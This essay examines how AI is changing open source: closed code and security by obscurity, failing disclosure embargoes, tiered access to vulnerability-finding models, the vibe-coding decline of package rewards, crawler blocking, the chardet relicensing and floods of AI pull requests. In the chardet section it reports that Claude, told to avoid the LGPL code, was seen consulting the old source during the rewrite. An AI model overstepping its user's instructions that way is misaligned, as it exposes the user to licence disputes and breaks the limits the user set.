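It is harder to say whether public code helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. But outside programmers and security researchers can examine public code and report what they find. A company that closes its code can still have its own engineers scan it with the same AI tools, so it gives up only the outsiders' help. The strongest form of Cal.com's argument is that a company loses almost nothing by closing its code if outsiders contribute little.

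Whether hiding source code stops attackers depends on what else they can get. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* accuses Cal.com of relying on "security through obscurity." It cites an article by Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, about an experiment with a 1986 program for the Apple IIe computer. An AI model given only the program's machine instructions reconstructed its logic and found a subtle bug. If AI can do the same with large modern programs, anyone who sells software that customers install is publishing something close to its source code.

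That example applies less to Cal.com, because most of its customers use a service that runs on the company's own computers. An attacker without the code can only send requests to the service and study the answers. However, anyone who downloaded the code before 14 April 2026 still has it, and Cal.diy and the commercial product descend largely from the same code. Closing the code therefore does most to make the product harder to exploit in the parts that the company has rewritten since.

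### Who looks inside a closed system

Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole everything but the key. Specialists now call relying on a secret design "security by obscurity", and most reject it from experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to examine whether they are right.

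The players in their model search for flaws. "Good hats" report what they find so someone can fix it, and "bad hats" exploit or sell it. Each player chooses at most one system to examine. Examining an open system costs nothing, and examining a closed one costs k. Bad hats tend to value a flaw more than good hats do, because ransom and theft are worth more than a good reputation or a bug bounty, the fee some companies pay for a report.

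Several players may examine the same system, and the model decides by a weighted lottery who finds the flaw first. If player i has skill s_i and w is a function that rises with skill, the player's chance of winning against n − 1 others is

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + … + w(s_n))

A player with weight 3 beats one with weight 1 three times out of four. If a third player with weight 4 joins, the first player's chance of winning falls to three in eight. Each extra player makes a system less attractive to the others, an effect Park and Park call congestion. Some players therefore leave the open system for the closed one, where they have fewer rivals.

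Only players who expect a large reward find it worthwhile to move to the closed system. Suppose moving raises a player's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and examining the closed system costs 2. A bad hat who would earn 10 from the flaw gains 3 on average, which exceeds the cost, and moves. A good hat who would earn 5 gains only 1.5 and stays with the open system. The cost was meant to keep attackers out, but it mainly discourages defenders, a kind of effect economists call adverse selection.

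Park and Park prove their main result, Theorem 2, for any number of searchers and for several open and closed systems that differ in value. If searchers examine any closed systems, attackers win a larger share of the value found in closed systems than in open ones. Their share is larger than the fraction of searchers who are attackers in closed systems, and smaller than that fraction in open systems. The theorem also shows that, if there are enough searchers and attackers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards, a defender is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and an attacker is less likely to be.

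A worked example shows how large the effect can be. It uses the rewards in the paper's numerical appendix, where a fifth of searchers are attackers. Attackers' rewards average 2 and defenders' average 1, and in both groups small rewards are common and large ones rare. Suppose an average of 16 equally skilled people search one open and one otherwise identical closed system, and examining the closed one costs 0.5. In equilibrium, a searcher examines the closed system only if their reward is above about 2. About 37 per cent of attackers have rewards that high, but only 13 per cent of defenders do. Attackers therefore make up 41 per cent of those examining the closed system and 15 per cent of those examining the open one.

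The table gives the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first, in this case and in three others.

| Average number of searchers | Cost of examining the closed system | Attacker first, open system | Attacker first, closed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 15% | 38% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 9% | 17% |

The third row supports Cal.com's decision. If few people search and the closed system is hard to examine, most likely nobody examines it, and hiding the code protects it. The theorem still holds, since attackers make up nearly two thirds of the few who do look, but there are hardly any of them. Park and Park consider this much difficulty unrealistic, because security researchers have a long record of examining closed products. They also calculate how many searchers are needed for the open system to be safer. The number is below about 60 for most of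 their settings, but rises to 4,303 when closed systems are hard to examine, skills vary widely and attackers' rewards hardly differ from defenders'. These are cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower. A scheduling program attracts fewer searchers than a web browser, so hiding the code could still protect a small company.

Park and Park's model assumes that examining a closed system costs everyone the same, but the company's own engineers can read the code without that cost. If they find most flaws before outsiders do, the mix of attackers and defenders among outside searchers matters less. The model also understates what a company with closed code can do to attract defenders. Park and Park's definition of "open" includes good documentation, bounties, and a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, as well as public code. A company can offer bounties and that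 promise without publishing its source, which lowers the cost for defenders and does little for attackers.

Another assumption that favors open systems is that examining them costs nothing. In practice, running a strong AI model over a large program costs money. Park and Park acknowledge that if every searcher paid a small cost, their result for very large numbers of searchers might fail, because only people with large rewards would examine anything. They expect open systems to remain safer for realistic numbers of searchers.

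### What AI changes in the model

Park and Park leave an explicit treatment of AI to future work but briefly suggest its possible effects. AI brings in more searchers, which moves a system towards the conditions of their theorem. It may also raise attackers' rewards by making flaws cheaper to exploit, and lower defenders' satisfaction if nobody repairs the flaws they report. Both changes would widen the gap between the two groups and strengthen the case against secrecy.

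AI may also make closed systems cheaper to examine, as the Apple IIe experiment suggests, in which case the table's second and fourth rows apply. For the system with 16 searchers, the attackers' advantage in the closed system shrinks because more defenders examine it. If examining it cost nothing, attackers would be first 20 per cent of the time in both the open and closed systems, and secrecy would make no difference. The system with two searchers was safer closed at a cost of 2, but would be safer open at 0.05. A company that closes its code because it expects few people to examine the closed version is relying on a cost that AI may soon reduce.

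An AI system can also examine many programs in one night, whereas most searchers in the paper choose a single target. Park and Park also consider searchers who can examine as many systems as they like. Everyone then examines every open system, so attackers' share of the wins there matches their share of the searchers, while their share in closed systems is still higher. The paper's conclusion still holds, but the open system loses some of its advantage because defenders no longer concentrate on it while attackers go elsewhere.

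A more serious problem is that the model leaves out repairs. Park and Park count a system as safer if a defender is more likely to find the flaw first, because the defender will have it fixed. But if maintainers have a long queue of reports, a flaw that a defender finds in May could still be there when an attacker finds it in July. The next table starts from the first row of the previous one and assumes, pessimistically, that every flaw not repaired in time leads to an attack.

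| Share of defenders' finds repaired in time | Attack on the open system | Attack on the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| All, in both systems | 15% | 38% |
| Half, in both systems | 58% | 66% |
| Half in the open system, all in the closed one | 58% | 38% |
| A tenth, in both systems | 92% | 89% |

Closed code is clearly safer only when its owner repairs flaws much faster than the open project does. If both sides repair half of what defenders report, the open system still has an advantage, but a smaller one. If both repair almost nothing, the two are about equally exposed. Against a company that repairs everything, an open project has to repair about 73 per cent of the flaws its defenders find to stay ahead.

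Paid engineers might well fix flaws faster than volunteers, but a company under no public pressure may be slower. Park and Park quote a security expert who recalls that software companies used to deny their flaws and leave them unfixed until researchers began to publish them, and they cite recent research suggesting that this practice is still fairly common.

Repair speed also depends on where the program runs. A company that hosts the software itself can protect every customer with one update, whether or not the code is public, but if thousands of people have installed their own copies, each of them has to update. Discourse can therefore quickly repair the forums it hosts even though its code is public, while an installed program with secret code may stay vulnerable on customers' machines for months.

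### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, runs the Secure Open Source Fund. Bellini, who develops a network-monitoring program, describes it in *What I learned securing Sniffnet with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026) as a three-week course with training, mentoring and $10,000 for each project. *Where should open-source security start?* (TechTarget Japan, 2026) reports on a round with 50 projects, 92 per cent of which switched on the five basic security features that GitHub recommends. This shows that maintainers will adopt protections when someone pays for their time and helps them, but not whether attackers then succeed less often.

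In a smaller trial that tested repair directly, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings from AI tools to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. Sun Media's *Open-source maintainers struggle to catch flaws* (2026), a Taiwanese report, explains the procedure. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a repair, which took about two days per project. They wrote to the maintainers only after this work was finished, and did so in private. The projects included Netty, which many network services use, and the image-processing program ImageMagick.

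By 15 November the maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the repairs had reached an official release. Ordinary users could therefore install repairs for about one in seven of the reported flaws, even though conditions were unusually good, with well-known projects, confirmed flaws and suggested repairs. The figures will have risen since, because some maintainers probably had only a short time to respond. No comparison group received the same findings unchecked, so the trial can't show how much the checking helped. An ImageMagick maintainer gave some idea of the benefit, saying that it used to take 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a report. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

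Craig-Wood's experience with rclone agrees with this. Forty reports took up a huge amount of his time, even though most were useful and he had AI tools to help sort them and draft repairs. Many other projects also have the separate problem of a stream of worthless reports. Even perfect filtering would leave maintainers with more genuine flaws to deal with than before.

*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes a week in October 2026 when a large percentage of websites went down after the discovery of a flaw in PHP. PHP is a programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites, and a few volunteers maintain it in their free time. Many people who had never heard of such projects noticed the outages. Quintin wants corporations to contribute both money and people.

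The outages do not show that openness was the cause. A closed-source program with the same flaw on as many servers would have left as many sites exposed, and fewer people could have helped repair it. The PHP maintainers also couldn't have closed their code as Cal.com did. Copies are on millions of servers and the sites depend on the code, so closing future versions would have hidden little and cut off outside help. Like the volunteer programmer compared with Cal.com earlier, the PHP maintainers lose little in an attack. This helps keep the code public, but it also means that the sites that suffer most of the damage do not have to pay for the repairs.

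Some large companies have begun to fund open-source security. WhyOps mentions $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026, funded by Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes industry groups formed for the same purpose. A grant shortens the queue only if it pays for the time of someone who knows the code, and many projects have very few such people.

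### How embargoes work, and why they are failing

Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they repair it, a practice called an embargo. It begins when someone who has found a flaw reports it privately. The maintainers confirm it, write a repair out of public view, and may warn a few organisations that distribute the software or depend on it heavily. On an agreed date they release the repaired version with a public notice, so that users can update before most attackers have worked out what was wrong. This is a narrow form of withholding, because it hides one piece of knowledge for a limited time and leaves the code open.

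The method relies on nobody else finding the same flaw during the embargo, and on attackers needing some time after the notice to build an attack. Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that neither expectation still holds. In August 2026 someone used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a flaw in a web library he looks after, and he received the report privately. He then opened a public request for comments on his repair so that more people could check it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for this type of flaw.

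He took this as a sign that automated systems watch public repositories for fixes and test whether the flaw can still be exploited elsewhere. He also tried an attack on his own computer, using an AI agent. Given only a rough idea of the problem, the agent found several related flaws and built a working attack in less than a minute. A maintainer's question on a mailing list could reveal as much as he had told the agent.

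Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, tried to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded with 13 of them (87 per cent) when given the public description of each flaw, and with one (7 per cent) without it. Another of his figures is the average time from the release of a repair to the first known attack. This was about 63 days in 2018–19, fell below zero in 2024 and is now minus 7 days, so the first known attack comes on average a week before the repair. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can lower it, so it does not describe the typical flaw.

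The ten-minute probes are evidence more about public repairs than about secrecy, because Madhavapeddy had not kept his repair private. Small projects often can't, because they need outsiders to check the work. His finding on his own computer is more worrying for embargoes, even those that everyone observes. If a vague hint is enough to find a flaw, anyone told about it could give it away, and someone who has heard nothing may still find it by running the same model on the same code. The rumour that led OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes equations had a similar effect, although that search cost millions of dollars and Madhavapeddy's took a minute.

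The length of an embargo matters more now that attackers are more likely to find the secret flaw independently. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it each day. Over a 90-day embargo the total chance is about 9 per cent, which is a reasonable risk to take for a careful repair. If the daily chance rises to 5 per cent, the total is 99 per cent over 90 days and 30 per cent over one week. The numbers are invented, but any large rise in the daily chance leaves little reason for long embargoes. Shorter embargoes carry their own risk, since a hurried repair can break something else.

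Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number to a flaw in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. He releases his fixes without waiting for the number and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog, which makes it harder for users who track flaws by number to tell what they need to install.

Public repairs can also expose flaws that remain in released software. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who looks for flaws that maintainers have repaired in the development version but not in the released version people use. The record of the change often names the security notice, so an attacker can learn from it what is wrong with the released version. Nisimi says he has found thousands of such cases, many in well-known projects. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support,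 and he blames the missed repairs on staff shortages and neglected automation. AI has made these gaps easy to search for, but maintainers could close them without new technology.

### Replacing the embargo

The most common proposal is to fix flaws and release the repairs faster, which InfoQ gives as Madhavapeddy's conclusion. Google does this with its Chrome browser, which it can update directly on people's computers. Madhavapeddy points out that developers of a language such as OCaml cannot do the same for the programs that use it. Someone has to rebuild each program with the repaired library, and the program keeps the flaw until then.

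Maintainers can also keep flaws private while they fix them. GitHub offers projects a channel through which researchers can report flaws privately, and Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, reports that more projects are opening one and that researchers are using it at record scale. The rise may partly reflect the growing number of flaws, but it suggests that many projects are responding to cheaper attacks by temporarily hiding reports, a much smaller retreat than hiding their source code. A private channel keeps the first report from leaking, but another researcher's agent could still find the flaw independently.

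Madhavapeddy also draws on a May 2026 paper by Pesoli and colleagues, who argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to confirming, ranking and repairing them. They want AI to do the mechanical searching and drafting so that maintainers can spend their time on lasting repairs, and they think defenders have a chance to work through old flaws before attackers get to them. The GitHub and Microsoft trial divided the work in roughly this way, except that seven researchers also took over much of the confirming.

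A more ambitious idea is to give defenders the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. This is an example of tiered access, in which some users get more access than others. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* lists the British government, the browser maker Mozilla and the network company Cloudflare among those that praised it in the first month. Governments and banks that had been left out soon asked to join so they could scan their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

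A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix flaws before it ends. A maintainer who can fix five flaws a week will fix 40 in an eight-week lead, whether the model has found 50 or 500. Risky Bulletin reports that the large organisations in the programme could confirm their findings before sending them on, but that many open-source maintainers were being flooded with reports and growing angry. Discoveries by well-staffed organisations thus create work for unpaid maintainers.

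Such a programme can exclude maintainers who want to protect their users, as Madhavapeddy found. He asked Claude Fable to examine his own library, and it refused because he did not have Glasswing access. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then did the work. The restriction delayed him, but it would not have stopped an attacker who went straight to the other model. The weaker model was enough for flaws that are already rumoured, but it had been given a rough location to search, so the restriction may still help with flaws that only the strongest models can find.

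Companies could also grant access by project instead of by organisation, letting a verified maintainer of a public project use a strong model on that project alone. The maintainer of a small library would then have the same help as a bank. Checking identities takes work, and an impostor who passed the check would gain a powerful tool, though only for one program. The arrangement would lower the damage L in the threshold model, and it would also raise the reciprocal return r, because maintainers would receive the access only if their code is public.

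## Use that returns nothing to the people who share

Most people who publish code or text for free get their reward indirectly, through the income, help and recognition that keep them working. Some readers of a program's documentation buy the hosted version its authors sell, others report errors, and a few join the project. When people have an AI system read the documentation for them, use of the program can rise while these rewards shrink. In the threshold model this lowers r, the reciprocal return, so sharing can fail even if the project has fixed every flaw in its code and nobody scoops or attacks the sharer.

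### How more use can lead to less software

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this process. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting it choose and assemble the parts, which are mostly open-source packages. The user may never learn which packages the program contains.

In the model, a user picks the package that best fits a task, then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. If the agent is as productive as direct use, half of users choose the agent. With the paper's preferred values, an agent that is 20 per cent less productive attracts about a third of users, and one that is a third more productive attracts 70 per cent. A moderate improvement in AI can therefore move most of a project's users to agents, where its maintainers no longer see them.

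Developers decide whether to build a package before they know how good it will be. Once they have built it, they release it if the number of users multiplied by the reward per user makes up for the time they would spend on packaging, documentation and maintenance. Existing packages also make new ones easier to build, so both growth and decline reinforce themselves.

AI lowers the cost of building, which encourages developers, but it can also reduce their reward per user. Koren and colleagues model this reduction with a "vibe discount", ρ, the share of a user's value that the developer loses when that user works through an agent. It ranges from 0, where the developer loses nothing, to 1, where the developer loses all of it. If a fraction v of users work through agents and all of the developer's income depends on users, the reward per user falls to 1 − ρv of its former level.

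The number of released packages falls in the same proportion, because a smaller pool of rewards can repay the work of releasing fewer packages. At ρ = 1, both approach zero as v approaches 1. Making software easier to build cannot prevent this, since developers still have to spend time on a release and get nothing back. If ρ is below 1, the reward never falls below 1 − ρ of its old level, so some packages remain worth releasing. The table uses the paper's formulas and preferred values and gives each result as a percentage of its level before AI.

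| Users working through an agent | Packages released, ρ = 1 | Benefit to users, ρ = 1 | Packages released, ρ = 0.5 | Benefit to users, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 87 | 85 | 101 |
| 50% | 50 | 77 | 75 | 105 |
| 70% | 30 | 64 | 65 | 114 |
| 90% | 10 | 42 | 55 | 151 |

When 70 per cent of users work through agents that return nothing, users lose more than a third of their benefit, although the agents make each package about 49 per cent more useful. If those users return half as much as direct users do, all software users gain, even though a third of the packages disappear.

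The size of the loss depends on how much users value having many packages to choose from. Nobody has measured this for open-source software, so the paper uses a figure of 1.5 from a study of video games. The figure expresses how easily one package can replace another. Raising it to 2.5, with everything else unchanged, cuts the users' loss at 70 per cent from 36 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Koren and colleagues' model has only one equilibrium for each level of AI use, so it has no tipping point, although they describe the decline as a collapse. Packages disappear steadily as agents spread, and they would come back if the reward were restored. This is the gradual kind of decline described earlier, and a late remedy could still work. Real projects may recover less easily, because maintainers who have left for other jobs do not automatically return.

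Koren and colleagues propose "Spotify for open source" as a remedy. AI companies already know which packages their agents load, so they could pay maintainers a share of subscription income in proportion to use. If 70 per cent of users work through agents, each of those users must bring in at least 84 per cent as much as a direct user to keep as many developers at work as before. The figure is so high because AI lowers the cost of building by only 12 per cent in this case. By the same formulas, the less demanding target of leaving users no worse off than before AI would require about 35 per cent, with fewer developers and fewer packages.

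If only one company paid by use, it would bear a cost that its competitors avoided, so the proposal needs the companies to act together. Payment by use would also give developers a reason to make agents load their packages unnecessarily, and it would not replace the bug reports and new contributors that direct users used to bring.

### Which authors depend on visitors

The assumption that a developer's reward rises and falls with direct visits fits some projects much better than others. It fits Tailwind CSS, a tool for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues quote its creator, Adam Wathan, who said in 2026 that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue close to 80 per cent, though Tailwind was more popular than ever. Weekly downloads had risen steadily, while public questions about it had declined.

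Revenue fell twice as much as traffic, so the missing visitors may explain only part of the loss. Tailwind's company sells ready-made page designs, and customers who can ask an agent for a similar design have less reason to buy one, even if they still read the documentation. Revenue sharing based on use of the free package would pay for the lost visits, but it would not bring back demand for designs that AI can make.

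Other authors have income that hardly depends on visits. Companies pay employees to maintain code that their own products need, and foundations give grants. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. Their model treats such support as income that does not depend on users. If 70 per cent of users switched to agents that returned nothing, this support would have to make up 84 per cent of income to keep as many developers at work. They judge that many parts of open source fall well short of that.

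Companies that sell open-source products report a much better experience. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026) surveyed 225 founders and leaders of such companies, and 72 per cent reported a net positive effect from AI. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) quotes further results from the survey, in which only 8 per cent reported a negative effect and most companies had not changed their strategy because of AI. Those that had were nearly twice as likely to open more of their core product as to close it.

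Two survey findings help explain the difference from Tailwind. First, companies named internal productivity as a benefit most often, at 73 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for new ways to earn money. Koren and colleagues' model also predicts gains while AI helps developers build and users still come to the project directly. With their preferred values, the amount of AI use that would otherwise reduce users' benefit by a third instead leads developers to start 16 per cent more projects. Second, 63 per cent of the companies earned money from support and services, and 49 per cent from running the software for customers. A business that needs help or hosting still has to buy it from someone, even if an agent wrote the code that connects to the product.

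The survey covers the people most likely to have adapted. The questionnaire, the Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026), was aimed at founders and enterprise leaders rather than unpaid maintainers. Companies that had failed, or had left open source as Cal.com did, were also less likely to answer. Respondents also judged AI's overall effect, which can be positive for a company that saves more on programming than it loses from customers leaving.

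The survey therefore narrows the vibe-coding model's application but does not refute it. Volunteers who work for recognition and small companies that find customers through their documentation are the most exposed, while companies that sell hosting or support are much less exposed. Matthieu Lavergne of Serena, the venture capital firm that produced the study with the foundation, expects AI agents to become open source's largest users. That would help the companies only if somebody paid for what the agents use.

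### Questions and readers that moved elsewhere

Written knowledge gives a cleaner test than software, because sites can count readers and contributions separately. At Stack Overflow, though, the two largely overlap, because each new question is itself a contribution. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and others, who compared Stack Overflow with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen about 25 per cent relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the loss went beyond beginners' repeated questions. Traffic has continued to fall sharply since.

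The comparison with other sites makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the early fall. AI's share of the later decline is harder to estimate, because every programmer now has access to it and no unaffected group remains for comparison. Readers also have less reason to ask in public once fewer people are there to answer, and this feedback creates a tipping threshold.

Wikipedia's readers and writers are mostly different people, so a fall in reading can take much longer to affect the articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, human visits had seemed to be holding up until the foundation traced a spike from Brazil in May to bots designed to look like people. It found the decline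 after improving its bot detection and recounting. Other sites that count disguised bots as readers could also miss a fall in human traffic.

The Wikimedia Foundation blames the 8 per cent fall in Wikipedia's traffic over one year on AI summaries in search results, chatbots and young people's preference for social video. BestMediaInfo's *Wikipedia traffic drops 8%* notes that Google disputes the claim about its summaries. The figure alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed or whether fewer people edit. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors in future. This is plausible because new editors usually start as readers, but a fall in page views is at best an early sign of it.

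Meanwhile, machines read Wikipedia more than ever. Pew Research Center puts views by crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors at more than 88 billion in 2025. Bots don't use up the articles they read, but running the servers and detecting disguised bots cost money, which comes largely from donations by human readers.

### Closing the door to crawlers

A website can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, to stay away. It usually does this with a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers and the parts of the site they should avoid. People can still read everything, so in the terms used here, the site withholds its work from one kind of reader.

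*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of this retreat. It traced how the rules had changed on 14,000 web domains whose text developers had used to train AI models. In a single year, from 2023 to 2024, about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a widely used training collection, became fully off limits. The figure was 28 per cent among the collection's most actively maintained and important sources, presumably because they had the most to lose. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

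Since then blocking has become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites by default, so those owners now have to act to let crawlers in rather than to keep them out. Cloudflare said that more than a million customers had already turned on blocking in the previous ten months. That figure counts customers rather than amounts of text, so it can't extend Longpre and colleagues' percentages into 2025.

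These measures also shut out people who took nothing from the sites. Longpre and colleagues warned that academic and non-commercial researchers would lose access along with AI companies. In August 2025 Reddit told The Verge that AI companies had been taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, so it would let the archive save only Reddit's home page. Reddit had licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI the year before. AI companies could still get the posts if they could pay, but historians lost the usual way of finding deleted discussions.

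A request in robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator respects it. The bots that pretended to be Brazilian readers would have ignored one. Archives and university researchers generally identify their crawlers and are easy to turn away, so a general block can harm honest visitors more than the companies that prompted it. Admitting archives while refusing crawlers that collect training data would avoid much of that harm, but it doesn't help when, as Reddit complained, someone then collects the text from the archive.

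### Copyleft and the cheap rewrite

Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes an improved version of a work to share the improvements. The LGPL, a milder copyleft licence, lets closed products use a library but requires changes to the library itself to stay open. The MIT licence, which Cal.com chose for its free edition, requires almost nothing in return.

Copyright protects code but not the job it does, so a company could always escape copyleft by writing its own program for the same job. The most cautious method is a clean-room rewrite. One group studies the original and describes its behaviour, and another group that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. For a large program this took skilled people months, and most companies found it cheaper to comply or use something else. Copyleft therefore depended on the high cost of rewriting as well as on the law.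 Willison notes that coding agents can now do a version of this in hours.

A dispute in March 2026 showed what this means for a small, widely used program. Chardet, a library for the programming language Python, works out which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, it was a port of a library from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Dan Blanchard has made every release since 2012. He had wanted to change the licence for years because the LGPL kept chardet out of the standard library that comes with Python, but he couldn't, since the original code was under the LGPL.

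Blanchard then had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the whole library and released the result as version 7.0.0, with the same name and interface, under the MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. He argued that they had worked with the old code for years, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. A comparison tool had found almost no similarity between the old and new versions.

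Low similarity to the old code does not prove that the new chardet is independent of it. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation into a very different programming language would also look new, yet most people would call it derived from the original. He adds that Claude's training data surely included earlier versions of chardet, and Willison had noticed that the model consulted the old source at one point. Others think Blanchard was within his rights. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, who saw no basis for requiring the new release to stay under that licence because nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it.

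When Corbet wrote, he expected the change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and have an uncertain outcome. An author who relies on copyleft needs to be able to enforce it. If a rewrite takes an afternoon and a lawsuit takes years, the licence protects the author much less than before, even if a court eventually rules in their favour.

Blanchard had maintained chardet for more than a decade, so he was hardly a free rider. A reader of Corbet's article who summarised the release notes reported that the new version was more accurate and 30 times faster. Chardet's users gained from this, but they lost the assurance that a company that improves the library will have to share the improvement. People who have contributed nothing can use the same method, such as the competitors that Cal.com was suspected of fearing.

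A rewrite copies a program as it was at one point, so the company that made the rewrite has to maintain its own version and repeat the work whenever the original improves. This takes almost no work for a small library that changes little, like chardet. Thousands of people constantly change the Linux kernel, so staying with the shared version is still far less work there. Copyleft is therefore likely to lose its force first among the small libraries that much other software depends on.

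### Hiding the tests and the documentation

Anyone rewriting a program needs a way to check that the new version behaves like the old one. Most open-source projects supply this as a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run a program and compare its results with the correct ones. An agent can write code, run the checks, and revise the code until every check passes. Willison (2026) observes in *tldraw issue* that a thorough test suite is now enough to rebuild a library from scratch, perhaps in another language. Projects that sell something alongside their code therefore have a reason to publish the code and keep the tests private.

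The best-known example turned out to be a joke. In February 2026 tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a shared canvas, announced that it would move its tests to a private repository. Willison took this as a response to Cloudflare, which had used AI to adapt the popular web framework Next.js to different underlying tools in a week. Tldraw had also proposed translating its source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse AI agents. Tldraw's developer later said that neither plan was serious. He wrote that moving the tests would slow the company's own work, and that speed mattered more than ever. He did not mind tldraw's decisions inspiring other products, and thought the value lay in continuing to make good decisions for customers.

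Tldraw can be relaxed because its licence already requires commercial users to pay. A company that earns money only when readers notice its paid products is in a weaker position. Wathan gave his figures for Tailwind while turning down a proposal to publish its documentation in a form designed for AI models, which he said would reduce visits further. He kept the existing documentation public.

Going further would hurt such a project more than it helped. Contributors use the tests to check their changes, and new users learn from the documentation before they consider paying. An agent that can't read one library's documentation can recommend a competing library instead, and the project would then lose users as well as visitors.

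## Low-quality contributions and limits on who may take part

A project can keep its code, tests and documentation public and still turn away changes from strangers. Anyone may read open work and build on it, while a project that is open to contributors also lets anyone send in a change, report a fault or join the discussion. Changes are usually proposed through a pull request, which a project's maintainers can merge into the official version or reject. Tldraw still lets outsiders read its code, and it was only joking about hiding its tests, but it now automatically closes every pull request they send, according to *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

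### Cheap to write, costly to judge

AI lets people write a plausible pull request with almost no effort, but a maintainer still has to judge it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains new rules for the programming language Rust and points out that reviewers do much more than catch bugs. They also decide whether a change is a good idea, and a change can be well written and still be a bad idea. Reviewers could once assume that whoever wrote a polished pull request had worked to understand the project and might stay, but they no longer can. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote.

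Security reports to the curl project, which develops a network-transfer program and paid bounties for such reports, give a rough measure of the extra work. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, cites figures from curl's author showing that more than 15 per cent of reports used to describe a real flaw, but fewer than 5 per cent have done so since 2025. Maintainers therefore had to read over 20 reports on average to find one flaw, up from fewer than seven.

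### What the contribution records show

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, compare the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests until it can't answer anyone. They gathered complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors, then looked for the same pattern in the records of 294 widely used projects. The records covered 2023 to 2025 and included about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues, which are public threads for reporting problems. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the trends of 2023 and 2024 and projected them into 2025. The table shows how far actual pull request figures differed from the projection.

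| Who sent the pull requests | Extra per week | Change in volume | Change in the share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| People who contributed only once | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

Almost all the extra pull requests came from people who contributed to the same project more than once. The share of pull requests that maintainers merged fell most for one-time contributors, from about a half to about two fifths. Their submissions may have got worse, or maintainers may have become warier of unfamiliar names, but the merge rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

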